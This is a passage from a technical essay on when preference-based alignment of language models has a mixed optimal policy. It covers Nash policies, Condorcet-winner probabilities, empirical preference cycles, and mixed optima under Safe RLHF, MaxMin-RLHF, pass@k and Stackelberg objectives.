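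The library example can produce mixtures even closer to a pure policy. Let group C, which ranks the bus line first, then the library, then the pool, make up a fraction ε of the population, and let groups A and B share the rest equally. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, the margins are ε, 1 − 2ε and ε, so the Nash policy recommends the library with probability 1 − 2ε and each of the others with probability ε. The policy is uniform at ε = 1/3 and recommends the library 98% of the time at ε = 1%.

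Groups A and B are then equally large, at 49.5% each, but group A nearly always gets its first choice and group B its last, because group C also prefers the library to the pool. As ε falls towards zero, the effective number of responses falls towards 1, so having at least three responses does not guarantee any fixed amount of diversity above that of a pure policy.

Larger mixtures can be just as lopsided. Any list p of positive rational probabilities over an odd number n of responses is the only Nash policy for some population. To construct the margins, place the responses in a circle and let each beat the next (n − 1)/2 clockwise. Set tᵢⱼ to 1 if yᵢ beats yⱼ, to −1 if it loses, and to 0 if i = j, and choose margins proportional to tᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ). The expected margin of p over yⱼ is then proportional to Σᵢ tᵢⱼ/pⱼ, which is zero because each response has as many wins as losses. So p scores 1/2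 against every response. By the parity argument from the previous section, no other policy is optimal.

The remaining step is to show that some population could have these preferences. Brandl and Brandt cite a lemma that any table of rational margins can be scaled to give the table for some population of people with strict rankings. Scaling every margin by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged, so requiring each person to have a consistent ranking does not exclude any of these mixtures.

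### How many responses a random game uses

Almost anything is possible, but Brandl shows what is typical when the margins are drawn at random from a distribution that is regular and symmetric. Regular means that, with probability 1, there is exactly one Nash policy. Symmetric means that reversing every margin between any group of responses and the rest produces a table that is just as likely as the original. Independent margins from a normal distribution with mean zero satisfy both conditions once they are scaled to fit between −1 and 1.

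Under these conditions, every set with an odd number of responses has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the support, whatever its size. Sets with an even number have probability zero, by the parity result.

For a set S with an odd number k of responses, the table of margins within S has determinant zero, so there is a list of k numbers that gives each response in S an expected margin of zero. With probability 1, this list is unique up to a constant factor and contains no zeros. It can be scaled into a policy only if all its entries have the same sign. Reversing the margins between some members of S and the rest of S reverses the signs of those members' entries, so by symmetry all 2ᵏ patterns of signs are equally likely. All the signs match in two of these patterns, so the probability that the list gives a policy is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

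Each of the n − k responses outside S must also lose to this policy. Reversing such a response's margins turns a win into a loss, so by symmetry each loses with probability 1/2, and all of them lose with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, the probability that S balances internally, gives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The result doesn't depend on k because a larger set is less likely to balance internally but has fewer outside responses to beat.

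With five responses, each odd-sized set has a probability of 1/16. There are five sets of size 1, ten of size 3 and one of size 5. The table also gives the figures for ten responses, where each odd-sized set has a probability of 1/512.

| Responses in the support | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/16 (31%) | 10/512 (2%) |
| 3 | 10/16 (63%) | 120/512 (23%) |
| 5 | 1/16 (6%) | 252/512 (49%) |
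| 7 | – | 120/512 (23%) |
| 9 | – | 10/512 (2%) |

For n = 5, the average size is (5 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 1 × 5)/16 = 2.5. For any n ≥ 2, the average is n/2. Each response belongs to 2ⁿ⁻² odd-sized sets, because such a set consists of that response and an even number of the other n − 1. That is half of all 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd-sized sets, so the Nash policy uses each response with probability 1/2.

The Nash policy can give no probability to many of the responses in the Smith set. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that NLHF could preserve the preference for every response. They observe that if the majorities are random, the Smith set almost always contains every response when there are many. With 21 responses and independent margins that are symmetric around zero, the Smith set does contain all 21 more than 99.99% of the time. But the Nash policy gives probability to all 21 only about one time in a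 million (1/2²⁰), and on average it gives probability to only half of them.

The symmetry condition is a strong assumption for real responses, because it means that no response is generally better than another. If many of a model's possible answers are poor, they will tend to lose to all the good ones and so fall outside the Smith set. The theorem may therefore describe the few serious contenders better than it describes everything the model could write. Calculating chances from how people vote, rather than from random margins, requires a different method.

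### How evenly it uses them

Zhou distinguishes between using an action and using it heavily. In a large random game with n actions for each player, an optimal strategy uses about n/2 of them, but its effective number of actions is only about n/π. With 100 actions, it uses about 50, but its probability is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 32.

Zhou shows that the probabilities, multiplied by n, are distributed approximately like √(2π) max(Z, 0), where Z is a standard normal variable. Half of these values are zero, and the rest follow the positive half of a bell curve, so many of them are small. The average of their squares, including the zeros, is 2π × 1/2 = π. The sum of the n squared probabilities is therefore about n × π/n² = π/n, and the effective number, which is one divided by this sum, is about n/π.

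Zhou proves the result for games in which all n² payoffs are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution with finite variance. The theorem does not cover symmetric games such as the preference game, where the margin of y over y' fixes the margin of y' over y. With 100 actions, the standard deviation of the number that receive positive probability is about 3.5 in Zhou's games and 5 in the symmetric games covered by Brandl's theorem.

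For preference games with independent normal margins, however, a short argument gives the same figure. The distribution of such a table does not change if we rotate it, so the list of k numbers that balances a set of k responses points in a uniformly random direction. We can generate a random direction by drawing k independent standard normal variables Z₁, …, Zₖ. The signs are independent of the sizes, and the chance that every outside response loses does not depend on the sizes either. So if the set is the support, its probabilities are proportional to |Z₁|, …, |Zₖ|, and the effective number is

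(Σ |Zᵢ|)² / Σ Zᵢ².

Its average is 1 + 2(k − 1)/π. Since k averages n/2, the average over all games is 1 + (n − 2)/π, which is 32.2 for 100 responses.

In this model, mixtures of three responses have an average effective number of 1 + 4/π, or about 2.3. Fewer than one in a thousand have an effective number below 1.05, so the almost pure policy above is possible but rare when the margins are random and no response has an advantage.

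## How often preferences call for a mixture

Ties aside, the optimum is a mixture only when no response beats all the others, and how often this happens depends on how people's rankings relate to one another. Brandl's theorem treats the margins as random. Liu and colleagues instead draw each person's ranking at random and count the votes, so in their model the frequency also depends on the number of people.

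### Two models of random rankings

In the impartial culture model, which dates from Guilbaud's work in 1952, each person independently picks a ranking of n responses, with all n! possible rankings equally likely.

In the Luce model, some responses can be better than others. Each response yᵢ has a positive weight λᵢ. A person picks a first choice, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights are 2, 1 and 1, the ranking y₁, y₂, y₃ has probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. If all the weights are equal, the model is the same as impartial culture.

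An equivalent description makes the calculations easier. Each person draws a score for each response yᵢ from an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ, then ranks the responses from lowest score to highest. The score is like the waiting time for an event that happens λᵢ times an hour on average. The chance that a person prefers yᵢ to yⱼ is then λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

### The chance of a Condorcet winning response

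Liu and colleagues fix the number of labellers, m, and let the number of responses, n, grow. If m is at least 3 and all the weights stay between two positive constants, the chance that there is a Condorcet winning response falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three labellers, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven.

With three labellers, a response y₁ is the Condorcet winner if no other response is above it in two of the three rankings. If two labellers each put about √n responses above y₁, their two lists share about one response on average. So y₁ has a reasonable chance of winning only if all three labellers rank it among roughly their top √n. Each does so with probability about 1/√n, so all three do with probability about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that there is one is about n times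 this, or n^(−1/2).

For general m, let l = ⌈m/2⌉. The lists of l labellers start to overlap when each contains about n^(1 − 1/l) responses. A labeller ranks y₁ that high with probability about n^(−1/l), and all m do so with probability about n^(−m/l). Most of the full proof rules out uneven cases, in which a few labellers rank y₁ very high and others rank it low.

We can also find the constant for three labellers under impartial culture. Suppose they rank y₁ at positions x√n, y√n and z√n. The expected number of responses that at least two of them prefer to y₁ is about xy + yz + zx, so the chance that there are none is about exp(−(xy + yz + zx)). Integrating this over all positive x, y and z, with the substitution a = yz, b = xz, c = xy, gives π^(3/2)/2. The chance of a Condorcet winner is therefore about 2.78/√n.

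May published this result for three voters in 1971 and proved that the chance tends to zero for any larger fixed number of voters, as Garman and Kamien had conjectured in 1968. The exact rate for five or more voters was unknown until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found it for every odd number under impartial culture. Liu and colleagues extended Sauermann's result to the Luce model and to even numbers of labellers.

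For even numbers of labellers the exponent is −1, but this doesn't directly give the chance of a mixture, because votes can tie and an unbeaten response is still a pure optimum. With four labellers, a response is unbeaten if it never loses by three votes to one or worse. Repeating the argument above with l = 3 suggests that the chance of an unbeaten response falls only as n^(−1/3).

As the number of responses grows, majority cycles become common much faster than Condorcet winners become rare. With three labellers and impartial culture, any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). With 300 responses, a cycle exists more than 99.6% of the time, but there is still a Condorcet winner about 15% of the time.

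Cycles appear easily when there are few voters and many options. For example, *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats sets of three metrics, such as accuracy and running time, as voters who compare language models. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It counts a subject as cyclic if any three metrics produce a cycle among any three models, so this result is weak evidence of how often a Condorcet winner is missing.

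### A few labellers or a whole population

The theorem keeps the number of labellers fixed while the number of responses grows. If we instead fix the responses and let the number of labellers grow, the result can be the opposite. In the Luce model, the share of people who prefer yᵢ to yⱼ then approaches λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). If one response has a larger weight λ than all the others, it beats each of them, and the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to 1.

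These limiting shares also fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward. The full population therefore has no cycles, and RLHF and NLHF have the same pure optimum. The cycles that Liu and colleagues find under unequal weights come from sampling only a few people.

The simulations give y₁ a weight of up to 1.65 and every other response a weight of 1, with three to six labellers and 100 to 400 responses. In a million runs of each setting, the chance that y₁ wins falls at the predicted rate. Yet at the highest weight, 62% of the population prefers y₁ to any given alternative, however many alternatives there are. With three labellers and 100 responses, y₁ wins only about 1% of the time, but with 501 labellers it would win more than 99.99% of the time.

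In *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, Pittel (2025) proves that under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of labellers, m, and the number of responses, n, both grow, even when m is much larger than n⁴. But impartial culture assumes that the whole population is split exactly evenly on every pair of responses, so even a very large sample only measures random deviations from a tie.

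For a fixed number n of responses and very many people, one response's margins over its rivals behave like normal variables with a correlation of 1/3. The chance of a Condorcet winner is then n times the average of Φ(Z)^(n−1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives an equivalent form of this limit. The table gives the chance of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture.

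| Responses | Three people | Very many people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 91% |
| 10 | 68% | 51% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |

A small panel can also hide a cycle in the population. In the library example, a random panel of three people reproduces the cycle only if it includes one person from each group, which happens 2/9 of the time. Otherwise, the panel has a Condorcet winner. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls from 7/9 for a panel of three to 37% for a panel of 11 and below 0.1% for a panel of 101. Sauermann proves that 7/9 is the lowest possible chance for three voters and three options when the voters' rankings are drawn independently from the same population.

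Liu and colleagues defend their choice of limit on the grounds that the number of labellers is finite in practice, while the number of possible responses has no bound. That is a fair description of the data, but whether the limit is right depends on whose preferences the model should follow. If it should follow the population's preferences, the labellers are only a sample, and a mixture that comes from sampling error does not reflect real disagreement.

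The same argument may fail for the whole of humanity, even though there are far more possible texts than people. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. But suppose that eight billion people draw rankings from a Luce model in which y₁ has an expected share of at least 51% against every rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random deviations, the chance that a given rival beats or ties with y₁ is below 10^(−690,000), so y₁ would almost certainly beat all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rivals. The 51% assumption may not hold, however, because the best response may have much closer rivals, such as slight rewordings.

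Training data can contain even fewer judgements per pair than a panel of three would give, since usually only one person judges each pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao et al.) describes a setting in which labellers see four to nine responses to a prompt. If people are evenly split on every pair and the judgements are independent, the chance that one response wins all its comparisons is n/2^(n−1), which is 50% for four responses and 3.5% for nine. A preference model that learns from many prompts may average out some of this noise, so its estimates may not contain the cycles found in the raw labels.

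Liu and colleagues also simulate large populations without sampling voters. They randomly choose the proportion of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the resulting populations have a majority cycle. This treats every division of the population as equally likely, a convenient assumption that no evidence supports.

### Bounded weights and independent rankings

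The theorem assumes that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights stays bounded as the number of responses grows. This means no new response can be worse than the best one by more than a fixed factor. Most strings a language model could produce are nonsense, so a realistic bound would have to be enormous.

Without the bound, the conclusion can fail. Suppose each response has half the weight of the one before it. The first response then has more than half the total weight, so each labeller ranks it first with probability above 1/2. If two of three labellers rank it first, it is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner therefore exists more than half the time, however many responses there are.

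The explicit upper bound that Liu and colleagues prove is also very loose. With three labellers and equal weights, it falls below 1 only when there are more than about 10³⁰ responses. The simulations suggest that the rate holds for far fewer responses.

The most important assumption is probably independence. In the Luce model, whether someone likes one wording of an answer is independent of whether they like a close paraphrase. In practice, people tend to rank paraphrases near each other. Suppose there are five substantive answers, each with 1,000 wordings. If three labellers rank all 5,000 texts independently under impartial culture, there is a Condorcet winner about 4% of the time. If they instead rank all the wordings of an answer together, agree on the best wording of each and disagree only about the answers, the chance rises to 84%, because it then depends on the number of answers rather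 than the number of texts.

People's opinions can also be related in ways that guarantee a winner, for example when they disagree only about how long a response should be. Sauermann makes a similar point with friends choosing a holiday rental. Some rentals are simply better than others, so the friends usually agree.

Related opinions can also make a Condorcet winner less likely. Sauermann's worst case is a population in which everyone ranks the options in the same circular order but starts at a random point, as the three groups in the town do. With three voters and 100 options, there is a Condorcet winner 3% of the time, compared with 26% under impartial culture. This result disproved Gehrlein's earlier claim that impartial culture gives the lowest chance of a winner.

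Liu and colleagues' conclusion still holds if a minority of labellers depart from the model and have arbitrary rankings, as long as these are independent of the others' rankings. The minority can be one labeller in five or three in nine. The remaining labellers must still rank the responses independently of one another.

### Condorcet winners in elections

Real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), whose data may overlap with these, finds no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections.

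Unlike political elections, preference data for language models usually have many options and few judges. Other kinds of vote have a Condorcet winner less often than political elections do. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 74% of them have one. Many of these polls may be small, in which case ties would account for some of the difference.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. Its collection includes sports results and city rankings as well as votes. Overall, 86% of its elections have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties with some others but loses to none. The remaining 6% would require a mixture. Among the city rankings, 37% have a Condorcet winner, 28% have a city that ties but never loses, and in the other 35% every city loses to at least one other. Cities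 are good in different respects, and the same may be true of responses to an open-ended prompt.

### Human comparisons of language models

The largest public datasets of human judgements about language models compare models, pooling votes over many prompts. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined four tables of preference shares from Chatbot Arena, covering text, image generation, vision and search. All four had a Condorcet winner, though the image and vision tables also contained majority cycles.

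The image table has eight anonymous models, A to H. Model A beats each of the others by at least 60 to 40, so a Nash policy over the models would always choose A. The next three models form a cycle, in which B beats D by 52 to 48, D beats C by 52 to 48, and C beats B by 51 to 49. If A were unavailable, the Nash policy for these rounded shares would choose B and C 40% of the time each and D 20%. But always choosing B would still guarantee a share of 49%, only one percentage point less than the mixture guarantees.

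Majorities this narrow can easily come from sampling error. *Game Arena* (2026) offers an analogy from 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of deception, between eight language models. Cycles appeared in the results when its researchers counted only some of the games, but not in the full data. The results are game wins rather than human preferences, but a small sample has the same effect on both.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether the inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes exceed what chance would produce. The analysis excluded ties and used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, with at least 100 votes for each pair. Xing converted each pair's vote split to log-odds and measured how much of the variation in these log-odds could not be reproduced by any set of scores for the models. This was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated data that fitted the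 Bradley–Terry model. Only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

Xing calls this the cyclic part of the data, but it can exist without a majority cycle. If 60% prefer y₁ to y₂ and 60% prefer y₂ to y₃, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69% prefer y₁ to y₃. If the true figure were 60%, the data would count as cyclic in Xing's sense, even though majorities prefer y₁ to both of the others. The result is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but only a weak reason to expect mixed optima. The departure from the model is also small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses 0.0013 bits of information per comparison.

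Khalaf and colleagues computed a maximal lottery from pooled votes, and it put all its probability on one model, which also suggests that there is usually a clear winner at this level. But pooling votes across prompts can create cycles or hide them. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and everyone ranks three models 1, 2, 3 on the first kind, 2, 3, 1 on the second and 3, 1, 2 on the third. Every prompt has a unanimous winner, but the pooled votes form the same two-to-one cycle as in the library example. If instead a cycle runs one way on half of the prompts and the other way on the rest, every pair of models is tied in the pooled votes.

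### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses, and their judgements can be inconsistent even on a single prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had several models judge long answers to the same question in pairs. Three answers formed a cycle 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle at least 25% of the time.

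*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. The paper attributes this inconsistency to biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, which a judge falls back on when it can't tell which answer is better. According to *ELSPR* (2025), rewording the judge's instructions has brought only limited improvement.

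When a judge like this supplies the training data, the preference game can have a mixed optimum even if people agree with one another. The mixture would then reflect the judge's errors. These models are older than the best current ones, which may be more consistent.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how often human preferences over several responses to the same prompt form a cycle or lack a Condorcet winner. The elections involve options other than model responses, the Arena data pool preferences across different prompts, and the studies of automated judges don't measure human preferences.

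The measurement would be feasible for a small set of responses. With ten responses, the knockout method described earlier needs at most 17 pairs. Distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split at two standard errors takes about 400 votes per pair, or 6,800 per prompt. Distinguishing a 51% majority takes about 10,000 votes per pair, or 170,000 per prompt. Gharat and colleagues show that when there is a Condorcet winner, fewer votes are needed if each losing option is compared mainly with the one option that rules it out most efficiently. But their method assumes that a winner exists, so it couldn't test that assumption by itself.

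## Other objectives whose best policy is a mixture

A developer may have good reason to train a model towards a mixture even when one response beats all the others. Some objectives limit the policy's average risk, protect the worst-off group of users, or count a success if any of several answers works. The best policy for these objectives can be a mixture even when majority preferences contain no cycles or ties. The mixture often needs only two responses, because the minimum of three applies only to the preference game.

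### A limit on average risk

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out, the method then maximises the expected reward subject to a limit d on the expected cost:

maximise Σ π(y) r(y) subject to Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ d.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in detail, with a value of 1 and a risk of 0.2, or cautiously, with a value of 0.5 and no risk. The limit on average risk is 0.1. If the model gives the detailed answer with probability q, the average value is 0.5 + 0.5q and the average risk is 0.2q. The best policy uses the largest q that the limit allows, which is 1/2. Its average value is 0.75, while the only pure policy within the limit, always giving the cautious answer, has a value of 0.5.

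A third answer can make mixing unnecessary. For example, if the model could also give an answer with a value of 0.8 and a risk of 0.1, the best policy would be to always give that answer.

Developers can set several limits at once. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, allows any number of safety measures, each with its own threshold. With K limits, some optimal policy uses at most K + 1 responses.

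To prove this, take an optimal policy with more than K + 1 responses in its support. We want to shift probability among these responses without changing the total probability or any of the K averages. This gives K + 1 linear equations in more than K + 1 unknowns, so a non-zero solution exists. The shift cannot change the average reward, since otherwise the shift or its reverse would improve on an optimal policy. We can therefore continue the shift until some response has no probability left, and repeat until at most K + 1 responses remain.

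The same bound holds for systems that make a series of decisions. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) gives conditions under which a problem with N limits has an optimal policy that mixes N + 1 simpler ones. Adding a limit on the sum of quantities that are already limited doesn't raise this number. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) limit how often each of K sensors transmits and also limit the total. Because the total is the sum of the individual rates, they need at most K + 1 policies instead of K + 2. Likewise, a developer who limits three kinds of harm and their sum needs at most four responses.

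These counts assume that the limits apply to each prompt separately, but Safe RLHF averages the cost over prompts as well as responses. With N prompts and K limits, there are N probability totals to preserve, and the same argument leaves at most N + K prompt-response pairs with positive probability. Every prompt needs at least one response, so the model has to randomise on at most K prompts. With one limit and a million prompts, it has to randomise on at most one prompt, so the limit is almost no reason to randomise. On the others, it always gives the riskier answer if the extra value justifies the extra risk, and otherwise always gives the safer one.

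### Turning the limit into a reward

Developers usually train a model under such a limit by including the limit in the reward. The model maximises r(y) − λ(c(y) − d), and they raise the multiplier λ when the average cost is above the limit d and lower it when it is below. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the version with several limits, each with its own multiplier.

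In the example, the two answers have equal combined scores when 1 − 0.2λ = 0.5, which gives λ = 2.5. With a smaller λ the best policy always gives the detailed answer, and with a larger one it always gives the cautious answer. At exactly 2.5 every mixture is equally good, so no fixed λ singles out the even mixture. (A KL penalty avoids this, because it makes the optimum for each λ unique.)

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. Choosing each move with probability 1/2 is optimal, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so. They solve this by continuing to adjust the multipliers while the system runs. In the example, λ would then hover around 2.5 and the model would alternate between the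 two answers, giving each about half the time. This satisfies the limit in the long run without randomising.

### When the average hides the risk

Half of the answers in the example have a risk of 0.2, twice the limit. This doesn't matter if the risk is the chance that an answer leads to harm and the developer cares about the total number of harms, because the mixture causes as much harm on average as always giving an answer with a risk of 0.1. But if the limit is the most risk that any user should have to accept, the policy breaks it in half of all conversations.

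Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, and the limit is 0. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second response is unsafe. They also trained a model that met the limit on average while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

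Their alternative penalises only costs above the limit, so a very safe response cannot make up for an unsafe one. After training with this penalty, 96% of outputs from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, met the limit, compared with 91% under Safe RLHF. These figures come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated 72% of the outputs safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF.

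A strict limit on every response makes the best policy pure again, because it rules out some responses and leaves an ordinary reward to maximise over the rest. In the example, the model would always give the cautious answer, and the average value would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) take a position between these two in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Their strict condition is that the trained model must not exceed any level of cost more often than the reference model does. If the reference model gives the detailed answer 30% of the time, the trained model can give it at most 30% of the time, so the optimum is a 30/70 mixture. In training, they relax the condition to a single measure of the gaps between the two distributions.

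### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to protect groups that a single reward overlooks. In one of their experiments, the majority wanted film reviews with a positive tone and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length. They therefore fit a separate reward r_g for each group g and look for the policy that

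maximises, over all π, the minimum over g of Σ π(y) r_g(y).

Suppose y₁ is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and y₂ is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. A policy that gives y₁ with probability q and y₂ otherwise is worth q to the first group and 1 − q to the second. The lower of these two values is highest at q = 1/2, where both groups get 0.5. This optimum doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so it is the same even if the second group is 1% of the population.

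If there is also a compromise worth 0.6 to both groups, perhaps a response that sets out both options, the only optimal policy is to give it every time. This guarantees each group 0.6, and any use of y₁ or y₂ lowers the average over the two groups, which leaves at least one group with less than 0.6. If the compromise is instead worth 0.7 to the first group and 0.4 to the second, the optimal policy gives it 77% of the time and y₂ 23% of the time, and both groups get about 0.54.

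With G groups, some optimal policy uses at most G responses. The argument for limits on risk also proves this if we look for a shift of probability that changes every group's average by the same amount.

The best policy depends heavily on how the developer compares one group's rewards with another's. Adding the same constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change how well they fit the data, because only the gaps between them matter. But it can change the best policy. If we add 0.5 to the second group's rewards in the original example, the best policy gives y₁ 75% of the time. If we add 1, it always gives y₁. One remedy is to measure how far each group's reward falls short of what its favourite response would give, because the constant then cancels out.

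The groups themselves may also be unknown. Chakraborty and colleagues infer them from the comparisons, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods of this kind generally assume clear group labels. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Any mixture is optimal for the first population, but only an even mixture is optimal for the second. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell these populations apart.

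*MPO* (2025) describes training towards the minimum as unstable and compute-intensive, since it needs several reward models. *APPA* (2026) reports that directly optimising the minimum left the worst-off group with a lower score than its own adaptive method did. One possible reason is that the minimum depends on only one group's score at a time.

Randomising also works less well than knowing who is asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers two equally common types of user who want different responses. A model that knows each user's type can give everyone the response they prefer, whereas any fixed mixture satisfies only half of users on average. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) found a similar pattern in automated decisions such as granting credit. Randomised rules made outcomes fairer across groups with little loss to the decision-maker, and rules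 tailored to each group did better than shared ones.

### Several draws

A user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. Suppose 50% of users want y₁, 30% want y₂ and 20% want y₃, and nothing else is of any use to them. With one draw, the best policy always gives y₁ and serves half of the users. With k independent draws, a response with probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the objective is to

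maximise Σ wᵢ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k),

where wᵢ is the share of users who want yᵢ. Extra probability for a response brings diminishing returns, because a second copy of the same answer helps nobody.

At the optimum, moving a little probability between two responses in the support cannot help. For two draws, this means that wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) has the same value m for each of them. The three values of 1 − pᵢ add up to 2, so

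m(1/0.5 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.2) = 2,

which gives m ≈ 0.194 and probabilities of about 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032. The table shows the optimum for other numbers of draws.

| Draws | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 35.5% | 3.2% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 33.3% | 18.3% | 73.3% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 33.1% | 30.0% | 98.4% |

The best policy approaches an even spread as the number of draws grows, however unequal the types are, but with few draws it can leave out small types. If the last 20% of users were split into two types of 10% that wanted different responses, the best policy for two draws would never produce either response.

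The best policy can be a mixture even when there are only two possible responses. Suppose 80% of users want y₁ and 20% want y₂, and the objective is to maximise the chance that at least one of two independent draws is the response the user wants. The optimal policy then gives y₁ exactly 80% of the time and y₂ 20% of the time, whereas the Nash policy always gives y₁ because most users prefer it.

However, independent draws waste the second answer when it repeats the first, which happens about half the time in the example with three types. A model that showed y₁ and y₂ together would serve 80% of users instead of 61%. Halpern and colleagues list a slate of answers like this among the ways to serve people with different preferences.

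In mathematics and programming, the usual measure of this kind is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes a test. A developer can train for it by drawing k answers and rewarding all of them if any passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For ten attempts, the rate is 9.1 when p is 1% and only 0.02 when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves, and once one approach works half the time, the model gains little by abandoning the others.

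This reason to mix applies only while the model can't identify the right answer. Once it can, it will succeed at the first attempt by always giving that answer.

### When one policy moves first

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, change the preference game so that the players move in turn. A leader gives a response y, and a follower sees it and replies with y'. As before, each player's score is the share of people who prefer its response. Without a KL penalty, the leader's problem is to

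maximise Σ π(y) min P(y beats y'),

where the minimum is over y' and applies to each y separately. In the ordinary preference game, the minimum applies to the whole sum, because the opponent has to choose a reply without seeing which response the policy has drawn. Here the leader's score is linear in its policy, as in reward maximisation, so some pure policy is always optimal.

Randomising stops helping the leader only because the follower sees which response the leader drew, not because the follower moves second. If the follower knew the leader's probabilities but not the drawn response, the minimum would again apply to the whole sum, and the leader's best policy would be a Nash policy.

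The leader chooses the response whose worst preference share is highest. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader and NLHF both choose it, but they differ when there is none. In the town example, 40% of people are in group A, 35% in group B and 25% in group C. The library's worst share is 40%, against the bus line. The pool's worst share is 35% and the bus line's is 25%. The leader therefore always recommends the library, while the Nash policy recommends the library, the pool and the bus line with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The Nash policy guarantees a share of 50%, compared with 40% for the leader's policy.

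The variety now comes from the follower. It recommends the bus line when shown the library, and the pool when shown the bus line. A user who keeps asking for another answer sees all three projects in three answers. Pásztor and colleagues compare this with independent draws from the Nash policy when the groups are equally large. Two answers include a user's favourite project 67% of the time with a leader and follower, and 56% with independent draws. With three answers, the figures are 100% and 70%.

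This advantage depends on the cycle. If the leader's response is a Condorcet winner, the follower's best reply is to repeat it, since any other response would lose to it. In the example with three types of user, if the remaining users were split between the other two responses, y₁ would beat both, and asking again would produce y₁ every time.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with each approach. They used five automated scores, for qualities such as correctness and brevity, in place of five groups of people. With these scores, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle among 20 responses. To test each trained model, they drew several answers from it and the same number from the original model, then used one of the scores to pick the best answer from each and compare the two. The table shows how often the trained model did better, averaged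 over the five scores.

| Training | 1 answer | 3 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 59% | 40% | 34% |
| NLHF | 73% | 72% | 72% |
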